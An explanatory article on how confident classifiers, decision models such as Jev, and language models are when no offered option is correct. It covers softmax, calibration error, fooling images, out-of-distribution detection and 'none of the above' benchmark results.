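# How confident classifiers are when a question has no correct answer

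## What confidence means when no answer is correct

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, for example to filter spam, route customer messages or flag medical records for review. It usually returns a confidence score with its answer. Software often accepts the answer automatically if the score is above a threshold and sends it to a person otherwise. This procedure assumes that one of the categories is correct. When none is, or when the question has no single correct answer for some other reason, the threshold helps only if the classifier's confidence falls below it.

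Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer on a third-party website, describes how a model called Jev sorted a message about failed payouts among four support departments: billing, technical, account and sales. Billing, whose description mentions payouts, got a probability of 0.97. If the next message came from a journalist who wanted to interview the company's founder, no department would be correct, because none of them deals with the press. The model would still have to divide a total of 1 among the four, and it might give sales 0.95 (an invented number), since sales at least talks to outsiders. Software with a threshold of 0.8 would then send the message to sales. If each department had received 0.25, the software would have sent it to a person.

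A question is ill-posed when no offered answer is uniquely correct because of a flaw in the question, the options or the evidence. This can happen in at least five ways.

### Five kinds of ill-posed question

No option is correct for the journalist's message because the list lacks a press office. The question is sensible and the message contains everything a reader needs to answer it, so whoever wrote the list can fix the problem by adding that option.

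When information is missing, one of the options is right, but the input doesn't show which. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medicine. A trial requires that a patient has had a symptom for a certain time, but the patient's record mentions the symptom without its duration, so nobody can tell from the record whether the patient meets the requirement. The paper's list of answers includes a label for insufficient evidence, which is defined by what the record contains and not by the model's confidence. With that label on the list, the question has a correct answer even though the duration is missing.

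A question can also rest on a false premise. The customer with the failed payouts was not asking for a refund (Jev put the probability that they were at 0.07). If the question is why the customer wants a refund, and the options are late delivery, a faulty product and a double charge, every option is wrong. Adding more reasons would not help, because each would still assume that the customer wants a refund.

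Some inputs are meaningless or unlike anything in the classifier's training, such as a support message of random letters, or a picture of a shirt given to a network trained only on handwritten digits. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses the digit network to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7 is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from the overlap between the two classes. Uncertainty about the shirt is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge about how to handle such an input. A network can learn middling probabilities for ambiguous digits from examples in its training set, but that set contains no shirts to learn from.

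Options can also be equally good, or in dispute. A message about a payout that failed because of a software bug could reasonably be labeled either billing or technical. Snowflake's *Measure, Don't Guess*, a post about choosing thresholds for sorting consumer complaints, advises counting either category as a match when both are acceptable. Disputes are harder because two reviewers who disagree on whether a joke is offensive may each be sure that there is a right answer.

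Even an ideal model would not give an even split on all of these. If billing and technical are equally good and the other two departments are clearly wrong, the natural answer is 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and its largest probability is twice the 0.25 that an even split would give. Confidence can justifiably be higher still when information is missing. If nine in ten patients with a record like the one above have had the symptom long enough, 0.9 is the right probability for "condition met", although the record does not settle the matter. The even split is the obvious target only where nothing favours one option over another. For a list without a correct option, or a question with a false premise, people disagree about what the target should be.

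### Three kinds of model

The oldest kind is the small trained classifier. Its developers fix the classes in advance and train the model on labelled examples of each, so adding a class requires new examples and more training. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) describes the standard design for text as a network such as BERT that reads the whole input in one pass and ends in a small layer with one output per class. Such models typically have 100 million to 600 million parameters and answer in 5 to 50 milliseconds.

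A decision model gets its options along with each request. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines it as a model that reads a state (the text to judge), a question and a set of options from the caller, and returns a probability for each option from a single pass, without generating any text. The company TypeSafe AI launched the first one, Jev, in mid-September 2026. Its founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls the class "System One models". The name "decision models" is the one that Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred a week later. By October there were rivals, among them Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. (Roitman uses "System 1 decision model" more broadly and counts small trained classifiers too.)

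Jev takes three main types of question, and the payout message example used all three. A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe calls this type "Noul", short for Bernoulli. Jev gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply today. A Choice question picks one option from a list, as with the four departments. A Score question places the input on an ordered scale. On a scale of Calm, Mildly annoyed, Frustrated and Angry, Jev gave Frustrated 0.66. A caller can send many questions about the same text at once, and Jev evaluates each independently, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a page about a conference talk. A later version added questions about the position of objects in images.

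Language models, the third kind, produce text, and a researcher can get a confidence from them in two ways. The first is to list the options as A, B, C and D and read the probability the model gives each letter as its next piece of text. *What Can't Jev Decide?* used this method to include five ordinary Qwen models in its comparison. The second is to ask the model for its confidence and use the number it writes. *General Decision Models* (2026) prompts for both a probability for every option and a separate confidence value, each between 0 and 1.

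A language model's stated confidence is generated text like any other. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the probability of a model writing "90% confident" does not establish a 90% probability that it is right. Almeida calls language models overconfident and inconsistent when asked for an estimate. He sells an alternative, but Roitman's summary of earlier research is also unfavorable. In that research, stated confidence showed almost no relation to accuracy, and the probabilities inside the model did better but were still off.

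### From scores to confidence

A small trained classifier does not compute probabilities directly. Its last layer gives each class a score, which can be any number, positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts the scores s₁ to s_K into probabilities:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

If the payout message gets scores of 5 for billing and 1 for each of the other three departments, the exponentials are 148.4 for billing and 2.7 for each of the others. They add up to 156.6, so billing's probability is 148.4/156.6, or 0.95. If the journalist's message gets −5 for sales and −9 for each of the other three, the exponentials are 0.0067 for sales and 0.00012 for each of the others. Their ratio is the same as before, so sales also gets a probability of 0.95, even though every score is low.

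This is because adding the same number to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between scores. The leading department is 4 points ahead in both messages, so the probabilities are identical and don't show how badly the options fit as a group. Ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the overall level of the scores either, because it rewards the network for its final probabilities.

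A network can still be unsure about the journalist's message. It could learn to give four nearly equal scores to messages that suit no department, and softmax would turn those into nearly equal probabilities, but softmax doesn't ensure that the scores are nearly equal. TypeSafe has not published how Jev computes its option probabilities, but because they add up to 1, they can't show how well the options fit the message overall.

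The most common measure of confidence is the largest of the option probabilities, the top probability or p_max. With K options, the level that corresponds to no preference at all is 1/K, called chance: 0.25 for four departments, 0.5 for a yes/no question. A top probability can never fall below chance. K numbers that add up to 1 have an average of 1/K, and the largest of them cannot be smaller than the average. It can equal the average only if all K are the same. (Rounding can blur this. Jev returns two decimals, so an even split among three options may show up as 0.33 each.)

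Jev also returns a field named "confidence", and this is a different number. For Choice questions He and colleagues give the documented formula as

c = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

which moves the top probability to a scale where chance is 0 and certainty is 1. The 0.95 for sales becomes 0.93. A top probability of 0.5 becomes 0.33 with four options and 0 with two. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, note that nothing but the top probability enters the formula, so that the answers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) get the same confidence, which works out at 0.4. Anyone who sets a threshold should check which number it applies to. A threshold of 0.8 on the rescaled confidence corresponds to a top probability of 0.85 with four options and 0.90 with two.

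Score questions use another formula because their levels have an order. Jev calculates the average distance of the levels from the most probable one, weighted by probability. It divides this by the average distance from the middle of the scale under an even spread, then subtracts the result from 1, with a floor of 0. In the frustration example, the average level was 2.34, counting from 0, which implies that practically all of the remaining 0.34 probability went to Angry, one step from Frustrated. That gives a confidence of 0.66. If that 0.34 had gone to Calm, two steps away, the confidence would have been 0.32. On this scale, confidence can reach 0 without a tie, for example with 0.51 on Calm and 0.49 on Angry.

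Stated confidence can fall below 1/K. A language model can pick "sales" for the journalist and write that it is 5% sure, far below the 25% of a blind guess, without contradicting itself. So "at or below chance" is a different test for each measure.

| Measure | Possible values with K options | What it takes to be at or below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 1/K to 1 | An exact tie among all options; below chance is impossible |
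| Rescaled confidence (Choice) | 0 to 1 | The same exact tie, which now reads as 0 |
| Stated confidence | 0 to 1 | The model writes 1/K or any smaller number |

Requiring all options to have exactly the same probability is a strict test. With four options, chance is 0.25, so a top probability of 0.27 fails, though no sensible person would act on it. It is therefore more useful to measure how far the top probability is from chance and how often it exceeds a threshold that someone might really use.

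Yes/no questions avoid the floor. If you ask the model a separate question for each department ("Should billing handle this message?"), the four probabilities of "yes" need not add up to 1. If no department should handle the message, all four can be 0.02, and each is then a confident and correct "no".

### Calibration when every answer is wrong

Vendors of decision models advertise calibration, which means agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives at 80%, about 80% are right. The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

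ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where bin b holds n_b of the N answers. Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, provide a clear bad case on ordinary questions. The open model Gemma had a mean top probability of 0.936 and was right 72.8% of the time, and its ECE was 0.208, exactly the difference between the two. Jev does much better on ordinary questions. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measured an ECE of 0.08 for it on a task of choosing software tools and 0.03 on a task of matching court cases to the articles of law they violate, using lists with exactly one correct choice.

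When every option is wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin, so the calibration error formula reduces to the weighted average of conf(b), which is the mean confidence. Munot reports that Jev and Liquid d1 answered lists without a correct choice at a mean confidence of 0.49 to 0.87, so their calibration errors on those lists were also 0.49 to 0.87. The top probability cannot go below 1/K with K options, so the error cannot go below 1/K either. A model that always splits its probability evenly has an error of 0.25 with four departments to choose from and 0.5 with two. No model that has to distribute a total of 1 over the options can be calibrated on a set of questions like this.

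When a classifier splits its probability evenly among the options, its rescaled confidence is 0, which matches its accuracy of 0 on questions with no correct answer. But on ordinary questions, rescaled confidence can be too low. If answers with a top probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, their rescaled confidence with four options is only 0.73.

One objection is that it is unfair to judge a model's calibration on these questions, because calibration is a property of groups of answers and this group was selected so that every answer in it is wrong. If a forecaster gives many days a 10% chance of rain, looking only at the days when it rained doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. Similarly, a model that is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 0.95 confidence is wrong on the other 5%, and the journalist example may be among them.

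The objection is sound when the defect can't be seen from the input. It is much weaker for the journalist, since anyone who reads the message and the four descriptions can see that none of them fits. A model that gives this message the same 0.95 confidence as ordinary ones has missed a visible difference. Roitman calls the ability to draw such distinctions sharpness, and he uses a spam filter to show why calibration is worth little without it. If 60% of emails are spam, a filter that gives every email a 0.6 probability of being spam is perfectly calibrated and useless. A high ECE on ill-posed questions is best taken as a lack of sharpness, because the model has failed to tell them apart from good ones. It does not show that the model's probabilities are wrong on average over everything it receives.

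### Two readings of an option probability

Whether 0.95 for sales is a mistake depends on what the number means. Let q be the probability that one of the offered options is right, and let r_i be the probability that option i is right if one of them is. If no two options can both be right, the overall probability that option i is right is q × r_i.

On the conditional reading, an option's probability is r_i, the chance that it is correct assuming the list contains the answer, so it only compares the options with each other. On the unconditional reading, it is q × r_i, the chance that the option is correct without that assumption, where q is the chance that the list contains the answer. For a well-made question, q is close to 1 and the two probabilities are nearly equal. For the journalist, q is close to 0, so the unconditional probability of sales should also be close to 0, while the conditional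 one can be anything, including 0.95.

There are good arguments for the conditional reading. The caller wrote the list and so, in a sense, vouched for it. If the message has to go to one of the four departments, sales may be a sensible guess, and a strong preference for it is not an error. The unconditional probabilities of all the options add up to q, so a model whose outputs always add up to 1 cannot report them unless q is 1. The conditional reading also fits Liquid AI's own description, which Munot quotes, of calibrated probabilities "across a fixed set of outcomes". *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) likewise concludes that Jev's probabilities are meaningful relative to the option set and are not a fixed property of each option.

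But the same experiments show that Jev's outputs are not strictly conditional probabilities. If they were, adding a department to the list would not change the ratio between billing and technical, because r_i/r_j depends only on how likely those two are. In the test, every added option changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by more than the variation between repeated runs. Munot's results are milder. He took lists with several correct choices, removed the one with the highest probability and compared the next one's new probability with what simple rescaling would predict. On average the two differed by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and dataset. It is probably fair to call the outputs roughly conditional.

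The conditional reading also leaves r_i undefined when q is exactly zero, because r_i is then zero divided by zero. No fact about the journalist could show that 0.95 for sales was too high, or that 0.95 for billing would have been worse. The conditional reading is a weak defence of the 0.95 for sales because it could be used to defend any other answer equally well.

Most users will instead take the number to be the unconditional chance that the answer is correct. TypeSafe's documentation, again as quoted by Munot, supports that reading: "Higher probability should correspond to a greater chance that the answer is correct". So does the stated training goal that answers at 80% should be right about 80% of the time, unless the reader asks which questions are counted. Stated confidences don't have to add up to a fixed total, so they can fit this reading exactly, and 5% for sales is the kind of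 value q × r_i would give. Whether the numbers that language models write are that accurate is a separate question.

Neither reading covers equally good options. If billing and technical are both right, each has a probability of 1 of being right, but probabilities that must add up to 1 can't represent this. An answer of 0.5 and 0.5 then gives each option's share of preference. An even split may also represent ignorance instead of a tie, and Porcedda (2026) argues in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* that Jev's answers contain a hidden share of ignorance.

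The two readings have quite different consequences for someone who acts on a threshold. Roitman gives the standard rule that, if a right action brings benefit b and a wrong one does harm a, one should act when the chance of being right is at least a/(a + b). If misrouting a message does four times as much harm as routing it correctly does good, the threshold is 0.8. On the unconditional reading, the desk compares 0.95 with 0.8 and forwards the journalist, and the error is in the model's number, which should have been near zero. On the conditional reading, the desk has skipped the step of multiplying 0.95 by q, the probability that some department fits. The product reaches 0.8 only if q is at least 0.84, and the model's answer contains no estimate of q.

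The caller has to estimate q, the probability that one of the options is correct, in another way. One way is to add a none-of-the-above option, whose probability then estimates 1 − q. Another is to ask a yes/no question before the Choice question. The refund example in Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* does both. The software first asks whether the customer is requesting a refund, proceeds only if the confidence is above 85%, and then offers "refund", "store credit" and "unclear". The most thorough check is to ask a separate yes/no question for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, this made each option's score independent of the rest of the list but lowered accuracy by about nine points.

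Tuning the threshold on labelled examples does not supply q if the examples are all well-posed. Snowflake's test used 300 complaints to choose a cutoff and 3,000 others to check it. All came from an archive of 1,689,573 records, after the removal of 61,686 whose products matched none of the seven categories. That was reasonable for measuring agreement with the labels, but it meant the cutoff was never tried on the 3.7% of records for which every category was wrong. Suppose 37 of every 1,000 messages to a support desk also fit no category, and 800 of the well-posed messages clear the threshold, with 95% of those routed correctly. If all 37 clear it too, the desk acts on 837 messages and gets 760 right, so its error rate is 9% instead of the 5% expected from the test.

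## Image classifiers shown noise and unfamiliar objects

Snowflake's test left out inputs that belong to none of the classes. Image recognition researchers have studied that case for more than a decade, partly because such inputs are easy to make. For example, a small classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits can be given a photograph of a car, or static, and it still has to divide a total probability of 1 among the ten digits.

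### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that people can't recognise but that a network labels with near certainty. They used two networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet was trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and got 0.94% of test digits wrong. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top-ranked label was wrong 42.6% of the time.

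The search imitated evolution. For each class, a program kept the image to which the network had so far given the highest probability. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random and ran the network on the result. The new image replaced the stored one for any class in which it got a higher probability. In one version, every pixel started as random noise and mutated separately. In the other, a formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes.

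On digits, both the patterned images and the pixel noise reached a median confidence of 0.9999 within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the patterned images reached a median of 0.88 after 5,000 generations, about the same as real photographs. Pixel noise reached a median of only 0.22 after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes had an image at 0.99 or above. A confidence of 0.22 is still more than 200 times the chance level, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes.

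Some of the patterned images contained traces of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that these traces are enough to produce a confident classification. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region it labels "starfish" is far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. An image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it looks nothing like the training images.

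However, these images are worst cases. For the patterned images, the program made about 2,000 attempts per class and kept only the highest-confidence results, so the experiment shows that fooling images exist but not how confident a network is on meaningless images that weren't selected this way.

Newer networks still have this problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and two later ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the second of which uses the transformer design also found in language models. With the original number of attempts, median confidence on pixel noise was 0.26 for AlexNet, 0.29 for ResNet-50 and 0.95 for ViT-B/16. With 50,000 attempts per class, the medians rose to 0.999, 0.80 and 0.99. The transformer was the easiest to fool with noise, and ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool overall.

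### Top probability as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured confidence on unfamiliar inputs that nobody had optimised. Their digit classifier was a plain three-layer network. For colour photographs they used a much deeper network, trained on either the CIFAR-10 collection (ten classes) or CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They gave these networks noise and pictures from other collections.

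| Network trained on | Unfamiliar input | Chance | Mean top probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten characters | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Digits | Printed characters | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs in grey | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Digits | Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Digits | Uniform noise | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
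| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The AUROC is the probability that a random ordinary test image gets a higher top probability than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

All the means are far above chance. The digit network gave uniform noise a mean top probability of 0.83, more than eight times chance. The AUROC for the same noise is 0.99, so the network was almost always less confident about noise than about a real digit, but its confidence about noise was still too high for anyone to recognise as "don't know".

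Both can be true because confidence on ordinary images is so high. In *ADS-C* (2026), a recent classifier had a median top probability above 0.99999 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A top probability of 0.999 is comparatively low for such a network, but a service that rounds to two decimals, as Jev does, would return 1.00 for either value.

A relative drop in confidence is useful only to someone who knows what is normal for the network. The desk that set its threshold at 0.8 because of the consequences of errors would let the average image of uniform noise through. It could instead choose the threshold that 95% of ordinary inputs pass, and measure what share of unfamiliar ones also pass. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) report that share for their own networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A digit network passed practically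 no noise images, but it passed 12% of clothing pictures and 37% of images from a set of handwritten letters. A CIFAR-10 network did much worse, passing 78% of photographs of house numbers and 82% of noise images, even though its respective AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.83 sound respectable.

The level of confidence on unfamiliar images also varies a lot between networks that do the same job. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had a mean top probability of 0.87 on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit classifier in Hein and colleagues' experiments, which had a different design and training, had a mean of 0.49 on the same kind of picture.

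### Scaling an input up

Hein and colleagues also proved that for a large family of networks built from ReLU units, there are always inputs that produce confidence as close to 1 as one likes. A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0.

A tiny network with one input number x and two classes is enough to see the effect:

score of A = max(0, x)

score of B = max(0, 2 − x)

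Suppose all training examples lie between 0 and 2, with class B near 0 and class A near 2. At x = 1 both scores are 1, and each class gets a probability of 0.5. At x = 2 the scores are 2 and 0, so A gets 0.88. Multiplying this input by 2.5 gives x = 5, where the scores are 5 and 0 and A gets 0.993. At x = 10, A gets 0.99995. The network is therefore more confident at x = 10, far outside the training range, than on any training example.

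The general proof works the same way. A ReLU network cuts the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. In the example the cuts are at 0 and 2. Now multiply some input by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the moving input can't leave a region and later return to it. Since the number of regions is finite, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on the score of class k is

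s_k = α·m_k + a_k

where m_k is the slope for that class in this direction and a_k is a constant. The lead of class k over class j is α(m_k − m_j) + (a_k − a_j). For the class with the steepest slope this lead grows without limit over every rival, and because softmax depends only on differences between scores, the probability of that class approaches 1.

The proof works only if the slopes differ. If the scores of A and B were x + 1 and x, A's lead would always be 1 and its probability would stay at 0.73 however large x became. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The proof also requires units made of straight pieces, and many recent networks use a smooth unit called GELU. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output kept growing in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is almost linear on one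 side and almost zero on the other.

The most important requirement in practice is that the input can grow indefinitely, which pixels can't do because they have a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of uniform noise and looked for the smallest factor they could multiply them by to bring confidence to 0.999. The median was 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for a network trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, but when they forced the pixel values back into the legal range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 0.95. The theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence for valid images, but it can evidently be used to find some that produce it.

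Softmax does not by itself make a classifier confident on unfamiliar inputs. In an older design, the radial basis function network, each score is a weighted sum of functions that peak at the training examples and fall towards zero with distance. Hein and colleagues also prove that, far from all the training examples, the scores are nearly equal, so softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K.

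### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. As inputs became stranger, predictions often moved towards one fixed answer, close to the best answer a network could give without looking at the input. For a classifier with ordinary training, that best answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If the classes are the ten digits and all are equally common, each gets a probability of 0.10.

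The experiments covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews. The test inputs included blurred and noisy pictures, and sketches of objects that the network had been trained on as photographs. The researchers measured how different the new inputs were from the training data by training a small model to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant that the model couldn't, and 1 meant that it always could. The higher the score, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant answer.

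Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers of the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights tuned to patterns in the training data. A strange input matches these patterns less well, so the resulting numbers are smaller than usual, and the difference grows from layer to layer. The final output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, and in a trained network these add up to roughly the constant answer.

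A four-class example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an ordinary image gets scores of 8, 2, 2 and 2, which give the first class a probability of 0.99. If a strange image produces the same pattern at a quarter of the strength, the scores are 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.60. At a tenth of the strength, it falls to 0.38, compared with 0.25 for chance. Softmax becomes less confident as the vector of internal features gets shorter, which is the scaling result in reverse.

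A classifier's output can still be confident after drifting all the way to the constant answer. If 90% of a support desk's training messages were about billing, the constant answer would give billing a probability of 0.9. If the output for a journalist's message drifted all the way there, it would clear a threshold of 0.8.

Kang and colleagues' test images had correct labels, since a sketch of a dog is still a dog, so their finding is more about odd-looking inputs than missing classes. Pearce and colleagues come closer to testing questions with no correct answer, because they gave networks images of things outside the list of classes. Clothing, for example, tended to produce weaker features in a network trained on digits, or unusual combinations of features, and both usually lower confidence.

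### When confidence rises and when it falls

The two results can both be right because "far from the training data" means something different in each. Hein and colleagues move an input ever further in one direction. Pearce and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, mostly use images with ordinary pixel values but unfamiliar content or appearance. A deep network filters such images, letting through only the features that helped to separate its training classes. Diagrams of two-dimensional data, in which confidence rises steadily away from the training points, leave out this filtering.

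The filter fails when an unfamiliar image contains features that the network has learned to detect. Pearce and colleagues found that this overlap explained more of the failures on standard tests than the runaway growth in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Hein and colleagues' results for the digit network fit that explanation, since mean confidence was highest for the images that most resemble digits. It was 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on clothing and 0.49 on grey photographs. The journalist's message is probably more like the letters than like static, because it is ordinary English about a company and shares much of its vocabulary with messages that do belong to a department.

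Deliberate search also defeats the filter. When Kang and colleagues altered images of digits with a standard method for causing errors, the network's internal features became larger and its predictions moved away from the constant answer. The researchers suggest that the alterations align the input with the network's weights. Evolving an image to maximise confidence presumably does the same, which would explain why fooling images score so high while most noise scores lower than real photographs.

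The drift doesn't always happen, even when no adversary has chosen the inputs. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a mean top probability of 0.83 on smoothed noise, against 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, although noise is surely the stranger input. Kang and colleagues found another exception in a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its answers towards the constant, but adding random speckles moved them away, perhaps because the network had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. They don't claim to be able to predict which kinds of unusual input will produce the drift.

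### Image models in 2025 and 2026

More accurate classifiers are not always better at detecting unfamiliar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. It tested 21 detection methods, including the top probability, on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76%, more accurate versions were better at detection on average (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was weakly negative (−0.08). Some training methods that raise accuracy also move the internal features closer together, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

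In the same comparison, the top probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.68. A low top probability is therefore a fairly good sign that something is wrong, but a poor guide to whether the image is difficult or belongs to none of the classes. For the support desk, this hardly matters if a person reads both the difficult messages and those that fit no department, but it matters a good deal if someone wants to find out which departments are missing from the list.

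Measures based on the network's internals can do better at this. One, which compares an image's internal features with those of the nearest training images, had AUROCs of 0.89 against correctly classified images and 0.84 against misclassified ones. But it was much worse than the top probability at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.63 versus 0.85).

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why the top probability misses so much. ViT-B/16 describes each image with 768 numbers before its last layer, and the top probability reduces them to one. Around any given image, small changes to the 768 numbers have a first-order effect on the top probability in only one direction and practically no effect in the other 767. Shin and Kim studied errors on known classes, not unfamiliar objects, but the information is lost in the same way for both.

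Vision-language models, a newer kind of image model, answer questions about pictures in text and are not limited to a list of classes, so some can decline to label a picture. *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) found that small models invented labels for unclear pictures unless the prompt told them to reject them, while larger models often rejected them without being told. With that instruction, the models rejected more pictures when the pictures were more heavily corrupted.

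A model that is given a way to decline may not use it sensibly. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to classify mammograms, then replaced the mammogram with a blank image, an unrelated image or no image at all. The options included "none of the above", which was correct in all three cases. Most of the models gave it little confidence and still gave about 90 to 100 out of 100 to the answer they chose instead. Only Qwen gave "none of the above" high confidence, at 75 to 100, when the mammogram was missing. But it chose that option almost regardless of the image, and when a real mammogram was present, its mean confidence in the correct category was 2.9.

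## Language models given multiple-choice questions with the right answer removed

In the mammography test, "none of the above" became correct because the researchers replaced the picture. Tests of language models more often leave the question alone and change the list of options. The researcher takes an exam question with a known answer, deletes that answer, and records which option the model picks and how confident it is. Running the complete question as well shows how much difference the deletion makes. (Munot's lists without a correct choice apply much the same idea to decision models.)

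### Deleting the answer

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. One question asks for a video's genre. The options are a news report on the history behind Christmas decorations (the correct answer), a documentary about holiday recipes, a travel vlog about Christmas markets, and a tutorial on making ornaments. After removing the news report, the researchers present the three wrong options in three ways. They add "none of the above" as a fourth option, tell the model it may answer "none of the above" without listing it, or ask only for the letter of one of the three.

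Adding "none of the above" gives the question exactly one correct option again. A model that recognises the video as a news report should choose "none of the above" with high confidence. If the model has to choose one of the three wrong options, it should have no confidence in any of them.

After the right answer is deleted, one of the remaining options may still be reasonable. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about what to call an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the exam's answer is fetus. Without it, "embryo" is a sensible choice because it is the stage just before. The researchers used GPT-4o to remove such questions. On a sample of 200, people agreed with its decisions only 72.4% of the time, so some doubtful questions probably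 remain.

### Choosing none of the above

Tam and colleagues tested 28 models from late 2023 to early 2025 on questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The models' average accuracy was 74% on the original questions and 35% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. When it replaced a wrong option instead, accuracy was 67%, so the phrase's presence alone did little harm. DeepSeek-V3 did best, but still fell from 91% to 66%. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80% to 21% and was one of six models that scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. This suggests that those six were avoiding the option, not just failing to identify it as correct.

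Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics but by 66% in business ethics. The researchers' explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem and then look for it on the list, while in business ethics it has to compare the options with each other, and one will always look best.

People also find these questions harder. Tam and colleagues cite an earlier classroom experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was correct. The students' score fell by about a third, while the average model's fell by more than half. Because the students answered different questions, the comparison shows only that both people and models do worse on such questions, not that people handle them better.

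Part of the drop could be due to ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the right answer can't notice that it is missing. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* by keeping only the questions each model answered correctly with the options in every order, so every model would have scored 100% on the unaltered versions. They tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024. On the MMLU questions that remained, GPT-4o chose "none of the above" 60% of the time, GPT-4o mini 44% and Llama 3 70B 23%.

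The researchers then asked about each option separately, as a yes/no question. GPT-4o rejected 73% of the wrong options, but Llama 3 70B rejected only 42%, though these were options to questions that it always got right. Wang, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model may choose the least incorrect option. It may rank the right answer above the others without treating the others as wrong, and so choose the next-ranked option when the right answer is removed.

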